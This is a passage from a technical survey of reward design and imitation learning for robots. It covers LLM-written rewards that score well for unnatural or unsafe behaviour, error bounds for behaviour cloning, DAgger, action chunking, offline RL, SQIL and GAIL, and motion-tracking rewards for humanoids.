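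All of this evidence comes from robot control with one language model writing the rewards. Another model might benefit from different choices. For instance, a weaker model would probably gain more from checks for coding errors.

### High scores for bad behaviour

A higher score is an improvement only if the score measures what the designer wants. Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how completely the policy achieved its task and, on most clips, how natural the behaviour looked.

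For the humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reference reward can be high for behaviour that is neither walking nor crawling. A supervised method that ranks candidates by this reward has no basis for rejecting such a policy.

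In one assistive task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate reward for the patient's preferences, but the search had not used that reward.

A study with two raters, both coauthors of the paper, cannot establish how often such failures occur. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But their judgment doesn't affect the measured force on the patient's arm or the reward that the backward hopping earns.

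Watching the video is not a reliable remedy. Human completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on Meta-World (0.78), but only weakly on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). On Assistax, people rated the policies higher than their benchmark scores because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. Some camera views also hid the outcome from the vision-language model, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the clips.

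For policies with high benchmark scores, the vision-language model's ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. If the model's ratings do not distinguish good policies from very good ones, an unsupervised search may stop improving. However, part of the difference could come from faults in the benchmark scores, which included the humanoid's reference reward.

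### What a person still has to specify

A supervised method needs a score that a search can't exploit. Suppose the score for the scratching robot is the share of time the tool spends on the itch. A rough policy that scores 90% then beats a gentle one that scores 70%. If the designer gives a score of 0 to any run that exceeds a safe force, the gentle policy wins. The language model can write the reward that teaches the robot to be gentle, but the designer has to include the force limit in the score.

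With an unsupervised method, the designer can instead write "scratch gently" in the instruction. However, the vision-language model needs the contact force to judge whether the policy complied, so the designer has to supply that reading along with the video. People who compare videos or comment on them need the reading too.

| Method | What a person supplies besides the task description |
|---|---|
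| Eureka | A score that measures success |
| Text2Reward | An outline of the environment, and comments on the behaviour |
| REvolve | Comparisons between videos, or a score in its automated version |
| RDA | An instruction that includes the manner, and evidence that shows it |

Even a clear instruction can be coded as a reward in several ways. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer reviewed, gives the example of keeping an object stable, which could mean limiting its rotation, the contact force, its visible motion or some combination of these. The review therefore separates evidence that a reward runs from evidence that it represents the task, both before and after a policy has optimised it.

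BIRD hypothesizes that the gap between score and natural behaviour will widen as automated reward design gets stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. RDA's results suggest that feedback about how the agent does a task can help, at least when the manner is visible.

Several newer methods change how the model searches for a reward. *R^2E* (2026) keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards found so far. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short, simple subtasks so the model doesn't have to search for one complicated reward. Neither change adds a force limit to a reward that lacks one.

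*GARDEN* (2026) designs rewards for teams of cooperating agents and tests whether a reward works outside the conditions used to find it. Its language-model agent chooses what evidence to examine, including the raw record of what the policies did. It selects one reward across several development scenarios, and the researchers then test that reward, unchanged, on scenarios withheld from the search. Designers can run the same kind of test with any of these methods by setting aside some terrains, objects or patients before the search begins.

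## Copying an expert instead of writing a reward

Someone who guides a robot arm to scratch a patient's itch also shows it how hard to press, without having to think of a force limit. Behaviour cloning uses recordings of such demonstrations to train an agent to predict the expert's actions, so it needs no reward or exploration. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model works the same way, with pieces of text as the actions.

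An imitator can fall short of the expert, fall short of the best possible policy, or fail to recover from a disturbance. If the best possible return is 100, the expert's is 80, and the imitator's is 75, then the imitator is 5 below the expert and 25 below the best policy. A walking robot that matches the expert under normal conditions may still fall the first time it is pushed if the demonstrations included no pushes.

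### Why accurate predictions can lead to poor behaviour

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to minimise its average prediction error over the states in the demonstrations. This error can be, for example, the share of steps where the policy's action differs from the expert's, or the squared difference between their actions. Training ignores all other states, so a policy with a low error can still suffer from compounding error, where mistakes lead it to unfamiliar states and it then makes more mistakes.

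Suppose a driving task lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for every step on the road, and an imitator picks the wrong action on 1% of steps. If it gets back on the road immediately after each mistake, it loses 1 point on average. If it has never seen how to return, it earns nothing from its first mistake onward. The chance that it is still on the road after t steps is 0.99^t, and these chances add up to an expected return of about 63. That is about 37 points less than the expert's, although the imitator's prediction error on the expert's states is 1% in both cases.

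Longer tasks make this worse. With an error rate of 0.1%, the imitator that never recovers loses about 4.9 points in 100 steps and about 18.8 in 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the imitator has twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake affects about twice as many steps.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a policy trained to copy an expert falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about εH², where ε is the policy's error rate on the expert's states, H is the number of steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. For an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the bound is 10 points. They also found a three-state example in which the shortfall grows with H².

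In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples. The designer trains a policy by cloning the expert and lets it act. The expert labels each state the policy visited with the action they would have taken there. The designer adds these labeled states to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. If the policy drives off the road, the training data will then include the expert's actions for getting back.

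Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give DAgger's bound on the gap to the expert as roughly

μH log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and n is the number of episodes. The recoverability μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always return to the road at once, μ is about 1 and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If a wrong turn leads off a cliff, μ can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also requires an expert who is available throughout training and a setting where a poor driver can safely practise.

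### How much cloning can achieve with discrete actions

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for a common version of behaviour cloning. Instead of counting wrong predictions, this version minimises the log loss, the sum of

log(1 / π(a | s))

over all the expert's steps, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. A policy that gives this action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1, while one that gives it 0.01 pays 4.6.

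For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap to the expert is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon appears only through R. If the learner chooses among a million policies and δ is 0.05, then for the driving task, with R = 100, 1,000 demonstrations keep the loss below about 14 points and 10,000 keep it below 1.4. If the task instead pays a single point for arriving, 1,000 demonstrations keep the loss below 0.14, however long the drive.

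The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same states. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, so the demonstrations are enough to estimate it. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R in reward. In the example with a 1% error rate, the learner disagrees at least once in 63% of runs, which limits the lost reward to 63 points. Training with log loss makes the chance of a disagreement shrink in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the runs.

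The result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and the guarantee weakens if they don't. It also assumes that the learner uses much the same rule at every step, as a neural network that takes the state as input does. If the learner has to learn a separate rule for each of the 100 steps, the number of candidate policies grows so fast that the bound for dense rewards becomes quadratic again, and DAgger can do better.

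Foster and colleagues prove, however, that with one shared rule no method can improve on the linear growth in general, even if it can query the expert during training and every mistake is easy to correct. They add that DAgger may still help in practice in cases the theory leaves out, such as when the network cannot represent the expert exactly.

The expert also has to be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. With dense rewards, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can then grow with the square of the horizon. A person rarely does a task the same way twice, so this weaker guarantee probably applies to many human demonstrations.

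Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning experts trained with reinforcement learning in the Atari game BeamRider and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with continuous actions. They varied the length of the task and scaled the rewards so that longer runs were not worth more. The gap between clone and expert did not grow as the tasks got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

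### Why continuous control can be much harder

The proof for discrete actions relies on the learner often reproducing the expert's actions exactly. A learner can do this for a whole run if it only chooses between left and right. With continuous actions, it may output a torque of 0.5003 when the expert's was 0.5, which counts as a disagreement. The learner is then almost certain to disagree with the expert at some point, which makes the bound useless.

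Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these tiny errors can grow exponentially, even if the system is stable both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially.

Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state is two numbers, x and y, and the action is two numbers, u and v. Here is one version of the pair.

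| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both experts bring x to 0 in one step and keep it there. Demonstrations that start with x = 0 therefore show only u = −0.6y and v = 0 in both systems. They contain no information about how to respond when x is not 0.

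A smooth policy that matches the demonstrations must choose roughly u = ax − 0.6y near x = 0, for some number a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.9 in System 2. x shrinks only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4 in System 1, and between −0.1 and 1.9 in System 2, so no value works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the size of x grow by 15% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

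System 1 is stable without control because a positive x lowers y, which then pulls x back. The learner removes this link when it copies the expert's −0.6y, but it has no information about what the expert does to replace it. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert.

The full construction also ensures that the learner makes a first error. Half the runs start in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from a limited number of demonstrations. Any error in estimating this curve becomes the learner's value of x on the next step.

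In the general theorem, the gap to the expert over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error that a good learner makes on the expert's states. The exponential factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can change between nearby states.

The theorem applies to policies that depend only on the current state, change smoothly with it, and add either no noise or the same noise in every state, regardless of how the learner found them. Reinforcement learning from the same recordings does not help, even if they include rewards, unless the learner can try out actions. Knowing the dynamics would help, because the learner could then rule out policies that make the system unstable.

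Policies outside this class can avoid this problem. Suppose a deviation x becomes either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, and the learner does not know which. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x uses the right sign within two steps, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to at most 0.024 before it drops to 0. A policy can also choose the sign by tossing a coin at each step, or switch it between ever narrower bands around zero. These policies fall outside the class because the first depends on time, the second adds noise that depends on the state, and the third is not smooth.

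Such tricks are not enough if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in this case, if the state has enough dimensions, the error of any policy learned from expert demonstrations alone can double at every step.

These are worst cases, and the Walker2d imitators show that continuous control does not always produce them. Still, a designer has to run a cloned policy to find out whether it works. In the experiments on the stable construction, the prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in actual runs rose. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because the system damped their effects.

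### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Many recent robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why this can stop errors from compounding.

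If deviations in a system shrink by 20% per step when left alone, ten steps without feedback reduce a deviation to 11% of its original size. A cloned policy that reacts at every step could instead amplify the deviation each time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy that executes actions in sufficiently long chunks, which can still be fairly short, stays close to the expert's path, with an error that does not grow with the horizon. The proof requires the system to be stable without feedback and the policy to be stable in the model of the system implied by its own predictions.

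In a difficult simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they carried out slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting many actions but carrying out only the first before predicting again was not enough. The arm suits chunking because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them and damps deviations. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this kind of stability.

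Chunking also delays the response to outside disturbances. At 50 actions per second, a robot that carries out eight at a time does not react to a push for up to 0.16 seconds. Chunking may therefore bring the robot closer to the expert in undisturbed runs but slow its recovery from disturbances.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. While the expert acts, a program adds random noise to the commands. If the expert commands 0.3 and the noise is 0.1, the robot carries out 0.4, but the recording keeps 0.3. The noise pushes the robot slightly off its usual path, so the next recorded actions show how the expert corrects for it. In the pair of systems above, noise would make x nonzero, and the expert's response would immediately show which system the learner is in.

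When noise is added to an expert's actions, the recordings need to keep the actions the expert intended. In HalfCheetah, noise of about 0.4 on each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved the imitator when the recordings did this, but the result was catastrophic when they kept the noisy actions instead. Zhang and colleagues also recommend including some demonstrations without noise, because noise shifts the average path away from the expert's normal one. They prove that this mixture prevents errors from growing exponentially in smooth systems where the expert can correct small disturbances.

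On HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data at once and never watched the learner. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, partly because the states a poor learner visits are not always useful to label. But noisy demonstrations mainly teach recovery from deviations of about the size the noise produces, so a designer who expects hard pushes needs demonstrations that include them. Adding noise may also be impractical for delicate work with the fingers.

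### When the dynamics change after training

The guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the learner acts in the same environment the expert demonstrated in. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even infinitely many demonstrations may be useless if changed dynamics lead to states the expert never visited in training. They therefore let the policy choose to stop.

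This method uses full demonstrations from the training environment, plus recordings from the new environment, such as dashcam footage from another city, that show the expert's states but not the actions. It selects one policy to act and a small set of others, called validators, that fit the original demonstrations equally well. The policy acts until the validators disagree on the next action, then stops because the demonstrations no longer determine what the expert would do.

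For deterministic experts, Goel and colleagues prove that such a policy rarely stops in the training environment and performs nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. The number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of a run if the total penalty in a run is bounded. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the policy stops. A delivery robot can usually stop and call for help, but a humanoid robot cannot do so halfway through a step, so its designer would also need to give it a safe way to stop.

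### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains on fixed recordings, as behaviour cloning does, but the recordings also contain rewards. The learner can therefore prefer actions that led to good outcomes, and may improve on the people or programs that produced the data. The main danger is overestimating the value of actions that rarely appear in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by keeping its value estimates low.

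*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods by how far each falls short of the best possible policy. The paper proves that no offline method can generally do better than cloning if the data come from a perfect expert and the environment has no special structure. Neither method has any information about states outside the data.

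Offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning when only a few states are critical. A robot in a wide corridor can take many directions and still reach the door, but it must steer precisely through the doorway. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards, so it can settle for any good direction in the corridor, while cloning ignores them and tries to copy the expert's exact direction everywhere.

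Noisy data can help even more. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the recordings cover the important states well enough, the loss of a conservative method can grow with the square root of the horizon, while the bound for cloning a perfect expert grows linearly. Both results assume that the total reward of a run is bounded. Q-learning can also combine the good parts of different runs, such as one where the agent reaches a doorway and then crashes, and another where it starts at the doorway and reaches the goal.

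The comparison uses the same expert data for both methods. The continuous control tasks include guiding a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze), moving objects with a robot arm, and controlling a robot hand. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze, medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
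| AntMaze, large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze, large, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Arm: pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Arm: open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Hand: hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Hand: door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Hand: pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Without tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the ten tasks. After tuning with only the recorded data, it did better on eight, but the differences are clear mainly for the robot arm. For the hand, they are small compared with the variation between runs. Cloning also had an unfair advantage because Kumar and colleagues reported its best result from any point in training.

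They then gave CQL the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts. Its success rates on the three arm tasks rose to 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%, in the order of the table. On the first task, switching from cloning to tuned CQL had added 9 points and switching to noisy data added another 62, so the data mattered more than the algorithm in that case. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that offline reinforcement learning cannot avoid the exponential error if it is trained only on data from an expert who never leaves the usual path.

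The results in discrete control are similar. In seven Atari games, tuned CQL outscored cloning on expert data, and it did better still when the dataset included data from earlier, weaker versions of the expert. In small gridworlds, cloning did best when the expert was perfect and the starting positions stayed the same, but offline reinforcement learning did much better when the starting positions changed.

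### When copying is the better choice

Cloning is hard to beat when the expert is good, the demonstrations cover the situations that matter, and nearly every step has to be right. On a path along a cliff, for example, every state is critical, so a learner gains little from knowing which actions are good enough. Cloning is also simpler to tune than CQL, and it can't exploit a badly written reward because it doesn't use one. But it copies the expert's faults, so if the expert scores 80 out of a possible 100 points, a perfect imitator also scores 80.

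*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tests how the number of demonstrations affects the choice. The task is CarRacing, a video game in which the agent steers, accelerates and brakes on randomly generated tracks. The paper compares cloned policies with the same policies after about 3 million further steps of practice. The reward during practice was +1 if five separately trained clones made similar predictions for the current state and −1 if their predictions differed too much. This encourages the car to stay in situations that the demonstrations cover.

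With one demonstration, practice raised the average score 61% above the best clone's for one expert and 112% above it for the other. With 20 demonstrations, the advantage shrank, and for one of the experts the best clone scored about 7% higher than the best policy that had practised. That clone used a Beta distribution, which produces only valid actions, so its actions never needed clipping.

The comparison somewhat favours practice, because the researchers used the game's own score to pick the best version of each policy from its training, which a designer without a task score could not do. The reward also became less useful for the policies with a Beta distribution. Wherever these policies drove, the five clones often agreed closely enough that the reward was almost always +1, which provided little signal for changing the policies.

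## Combining demonstrations with reward

The racing agents that practised after cloning used a reward calculated from demonstrations instead of from the task. Demonstrations can also provide a motion to follow, an estimate of how good each state is, or an initial policy to improve with a task reward.

### Finding a reward that explains the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains an agent on it. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it can learn to recover from mistakes by returning to states the expert visited.

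Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. An expert who walks from A to G in the corridor might be earning 10 for entering G, earning 10 for reaching the right-hand end, or losing 1 per step. A reward of 0 everywhere fits too, because every policy is then optimal. Adding potential-based shaping to any reward that fits gives another that fits. The differences matter when conditions change, for example if G moves to the left-hand end.

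Choosing between these rewards takes an extra assumption. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a common one, the maximum entropy model, in which the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. A reward of 0 everywhere then fits badly, because it would make a steady walk to G unlikely. Potentials are still undetectable, because they lower the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount and so leave the probabilities unchanged.

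Adversarial imitation learns the reward during training. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The agent earns more for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert. One version of this reward is

−log(1 − D),

where D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. It is about 0.7 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9.

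This reward is always positive, so it also acts as an alive bonus. In the Atari game Breakout, where the agent should stay alive, GAIL did better than SQIL with this accidental bonus but worse without it. In a task where success ends the episode, the same bonus would encourage the agent to delay success.

### A reward of 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent

SQIL, short for soft Q imitation learning, needs no discriminator. It changes ordinary Q-learning in three ways:

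1. Before training, the program puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer and gives every step a reward of 1.
2. As the agent practises, the program stores each of its steps with a reward of 0, even if the agent did exactly what the expert would have done.
3. Each update uses equal numbers of steps from the expert and from the agent.

Suppose the expert walks from A to G and then waits there, in an episode that never ends. With γ = 0.9, every state on the expert's path is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Now add a square Z to the left of A that appears in no demonstration. Stepping right from Z earns 0 but leads to A, so its Q-value is 9. Waiting in Z for a step first is worth only 8.1. The agent therefore returns to the expert's path, while a clone has no data about Z. (SQIL uses a slightly different Q-value that also rewards randomness, but the idea is the same.)

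As the agent improves, its buffer fills with good steps that have a reward of 0. Training on an equal mix of demonstrations and the agent's own steps keeps the average reward for copying the expert at 0.5 or more, and halving every reward doesn't change the best policy.

The corridor also shows a possible weakness. If the episode ends at G, entering G from C is worth 1, but moving back and forth between C and B is worth about 4.7, so an agent could learn to avoid G. Reddy and colleagues saw no such problem in their experiments, some of which ended episodes on success, but a designer should check for it.

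In the game Car Racing, the clone, the SQIL agent and the expert all scored about 700 when the car started parallel to the track. The researchers then rotated the car's starting position by 90 degrees, a situation absent from the demonstrations. The clone tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45. The SQIL agent, which had practised from this position, turned back onto the road and scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert. GAIL failed from both starting positions, probably because its discriminator had to learn from images.

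In Lunar Lander, starting from an unfamiliar position, SQIL landed in 89% of episodes, GAIL in 67% and the clone in 7%. Without practice data, SQIL's success rate fell to 12%, so the constant reward is of little use unless the agent can practise. These games used discrete actions. In continuous control, on a simulated humanoid and the running robot HalfCheetah, SQIL did better than cloning and about as well as GAIL.

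### Using a recorded motion as the reward

Motion capture records how a dancer moves but not the commands that would make a robot move the same way, so behaviour cloning has no actions to predict. A designer can instead reward the robot for matching the recording. *DeepMimic* (Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, 2018) did this for simulated characters. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the approach produced natural movement with less reward engineering and that many later systems follow it.

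In 2022, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues proposed adversarial motion priors as a substitute for complex reward functions. A discriminator compares the robot's movements with recorded ones, and those that resemble the recordings earn a style reward. The designer adds this to a task reward, such as one for walking at a commanded speed. The style reward replaces many hand-written terms for posture and gait, and the robot does not have to follow any recording moment by moment.

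BeyondMimic rewards the robot for matching a recorded motion moment by moment. The reward has four tracking terms, for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. Each term has the same exponential form as the velocity-tracking term of a walking reward, applied to the mean squared error over those parts. Three penalties discourage abrupt actions, joint positions near their limits and collisions between the robot's own body parts. BeyondMimic uses the same reward for walking, dancing and cartwheels.

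Under this reward, a robot pushed 30 centimetres to the left would have every body part in the wrong place and would have to lurch back to the recorded path. The program therefore shifts and turns the recorded pose to match the robot's current position and heading, keeping only the recorded height. The robot can then continue the motion from where it is.

Where episodes start also matters, because a three-minute recording may contain only a few difficult seconds. Liao and colleagues divide each recording into one-second pieces and start more episodes shortly before the places where the robot tends to fail. With this method, policies for three long recordings completed them after 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations, whereas policies trained without it still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balancing motion after 30,000. A Unitree G1 humanoid performed cartwheels, sprints and 360-degree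 jumps using policies all trained with the same settings.

### Moving the design work into the data

A short tracking reward works well only if the robot can perform the recorded motion. Robots and people have different proportions, so simply scaling a recording can put the robot's hand inside a box or make a planted foot slide. Researchers have often added reward terms for contact and slipping to compensate.

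*OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the motion before training. It connects points on the person, the object and the ground into a mesh. For each frame, it looks for the robot pose that best preserves each point's position relative to its neighbours. Apart from small numerical errors, it rules out poses where bodies overlap, joints exceed their limits or a standing foot slides. If the person's hand touches the side of a box, the robot's hand should touch it too, even if the robot's arm is shorter.

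The reward uses BeyondMimic's weights without further tuning. It has five terms: one for tracking the body, one for tracking the object, and the same three penalties. To test the effect of the data, the researchers trained policies on 39 difficult motions prepared by four methods, with the same training settings each time.

| Method that prepared the motion | Success with objects | Success on terrain |
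|---|---|---|
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |

A run succeeded if it triggered none of the rules for ending a training episode, such as straying too far from the reference motion. Policies trained on the worst data could therefore fail simply because their reference was impossible to follow. GMR, for example, kept the robot's hands in contact with objects almost all the time, but often by placing them several centimetres inside the objects. On flat ground without objects, policies trained on either OmniRetarget's data or a dataset from the robot's manufacturer succeeded every time.

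The design effort has thus moved from the reward to the motion data. The designer has to choose matching points on the person and the robot, model collisions and decide which contacts to preserve. The reward is also more detailed than the number of terms suggests, because the single body-tracking term covers position, orientation and two kinds of velocity.

Human motion is not always the right model for a robot. For a backflip off a wall, Yang and colleagues removed foot-orientation tracking because the robot's rigid foot has to meet the wall at a different angle from a flexible human foot. They also doubled the position error allowed before an episode ends, from 25 to 50 centimetres. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts.

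The recordings also limit what the robot can practise. When the researchers varied only the shapes and positions of the boxes during training, the policies did poorly because they struggled to explore far from the original motion. OmniRetarget can calculate a new reference motion for each box or platform height. Policies trained on this larger set of motions succeeded in 79% of runs across all the variations, compared with 82% on the original motions. However, the policies received no direct information about their surroundings, so a robot climbing a platform could not see that the platform was lower than in the reference motion.

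### Storing demonstrations with the task reward

Some tasks have an obvious test of success, such as whether a plug is in its socket, but an untrained robot almost never passes it. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) first tried rewarding a simulated arm for bringing the plug closer to the bottom of the socket. The arm pressed the plug against the outside of the socket, close to the goal but with no way in. An improved shaped reward guided the plug to the opening and then inside, but its weights needed careful tuning.

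The researchers then used a sparse reward of 10 for success and added demonstrations. A person guided a robot arm through the task 100 times, which took 10 to 15 minutes. The program stored these runs permanently in the replay buffer with their task rewards. The agent could learn from successful insertions before achieving one itself, and its value estimates could spread back from success to earlier steps in the demonstrations.

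On four simulated insertion tasks, with 64 runs each, agents with demonstrations learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. They also did better than agents that had the tuned, shaped reward but no demonstrations. They usually completed the task in a quarter to half of the demonstrator's steps, while cloning did poorly on every task. A single demonstration was enough for one task, inserting a flexible clip. On a real robot, the method again learned faster than shaping alone, but the researchers ran it only twice.

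### Looking further ahead than the expert's estimate

Demonstrations can also provide a potential for reward shaping. Laud and DeJong's reward horizon is 1 when the potentials are the true values, so the agent only needs to compare single actions. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) examines shaping with potentials that come from an imperfect estimate of an expert's values.

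Suppose the estimate for the corridor is correct for A (8.1) and C (10) but gives B a value of 7 instead of 9. An agent in A that looks one step ahead gets a shaped reward of 0.9 × 7 − 8.1 = −1.8 for stepping right and −0.81 for bumping into the wall, so it stays in A. An agent that looks two steps ahead gets 0.81 × 10 − 8.1 = 0 for stepping right twice and about −1.5 for bumping into the wall twice, so it goes right.

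Their method, THOR, trains a policy to maximise the shaped reward over the next k steps. With k = 1, it relies on the expert's estimate after a single step, as some earlier imitation methods do. With no limit on k, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with potential-based shaping. For values of k in between, shaping no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same, because the estimate for the last state remains in the sum. The researchers prove that if the estimate is off by ε in every state, the loss compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

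γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ).

With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is 99 for k = 1, about 9.5 for k = 10 and about 0.6 for k = 100. Looking further ahead therefore makes the agent depend less on the expert, but it also makes learning harder because more of the future affects each choice.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 25 runs per setting. In Acrobot, a discrete-control task that requires swinging up a two-link arm, looking several steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead. When they shortened the episodes to 200 steps, which made chance success rarer, THOR learned faster than reinforcement learning without the expert's values at every number of lookahead steps k they tried, and its results were clearly better at k = 50 and k = 100.

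In continuous control tasks with two pendulum setups, a swimming robot and a hopping robot, k had to be about 20% to 30% of the episode's length. Agents that looked only one step ahead learned very little. The researchers attribute this to a less accurate estimate, since the demonstrations covered only a small part of the larger state space. Shaping over the full episode also did better than no shaping. The comparison doesn't count the training that produced the expert, so it mainly applies when a designer already has demonstrations.

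### Cloning first and improving afterwards

Training an agent to imitate demonstrations gives it useful behaviour before it starts learning from reward. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo combined imitation of recorded driving with a simple safety reward. The combination helped most in difficult situations.

A clone can be hard to improve if its actions vary too little. Suppose an expert turns left at a fork 20% of the time, and the demonstrations include five passes through the fork. There is a 33% chance that the expert never turns left in those five passes. If so, a clone that exactly matches the recorded frequencies never turns left either, so it cannot learn from practice whether left is better.

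Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, address this by allowing for what the demonstrations leave uncertain. If n(s) is the number of recorded visits to a state, n(s, a) the number of times the expert took action a there, and A the number of possible actions, their estimate of the expert's probability of taking a is

(n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A).

At the fork, this gives left a probability of 1/7, or 14%. After 500 visits without a left turn, the probability would be only 0.2%. Adding equal random noise in every state would also make the agent try left, but it would cause mistakes where the expert's choice is clear. The researchers mix their estimate with the ordinary clone. They prove that the mixture has the same kind of performance guarantee as the clone but still tries every action the expert might take.

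In continuous control, actions rarely repeat exactly, so the program trains a group of networks on different random samples of the demonstrations. It adds more noise to the recorded actions where the networks' predictions disagree, then trains the clone. The program uses disagreement to identify where the robot should try more options, whereas Goel and colleagues used it as a reason to stop.

After cloning, the robot practises with a reward for success and learns a Q-function from the results. At each step, it then samples several actions from the cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The simulated robot in these tests receives camera images and a written instruction, as a vision-language-action model does (a robot policy built on a model that processes images and text).

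| Task and practice | Ordinary clone, before → after | Posterior clone, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated tasks, 2,000 runs each | 22% → 36% | 24% → 63% |
| Real arm picks up a banana, 100 runs | 10% → 50% | 20% → 80% |
| Real arm puts corn in a pot, 100 runs | 15% → 25% | 35% → 65% |

In the simulated tasks, adding equal noise everywhere led to a final success rate of 48%, so where the noise is added matters. The real-robot results are less certain because each comes from only 20 attempts.

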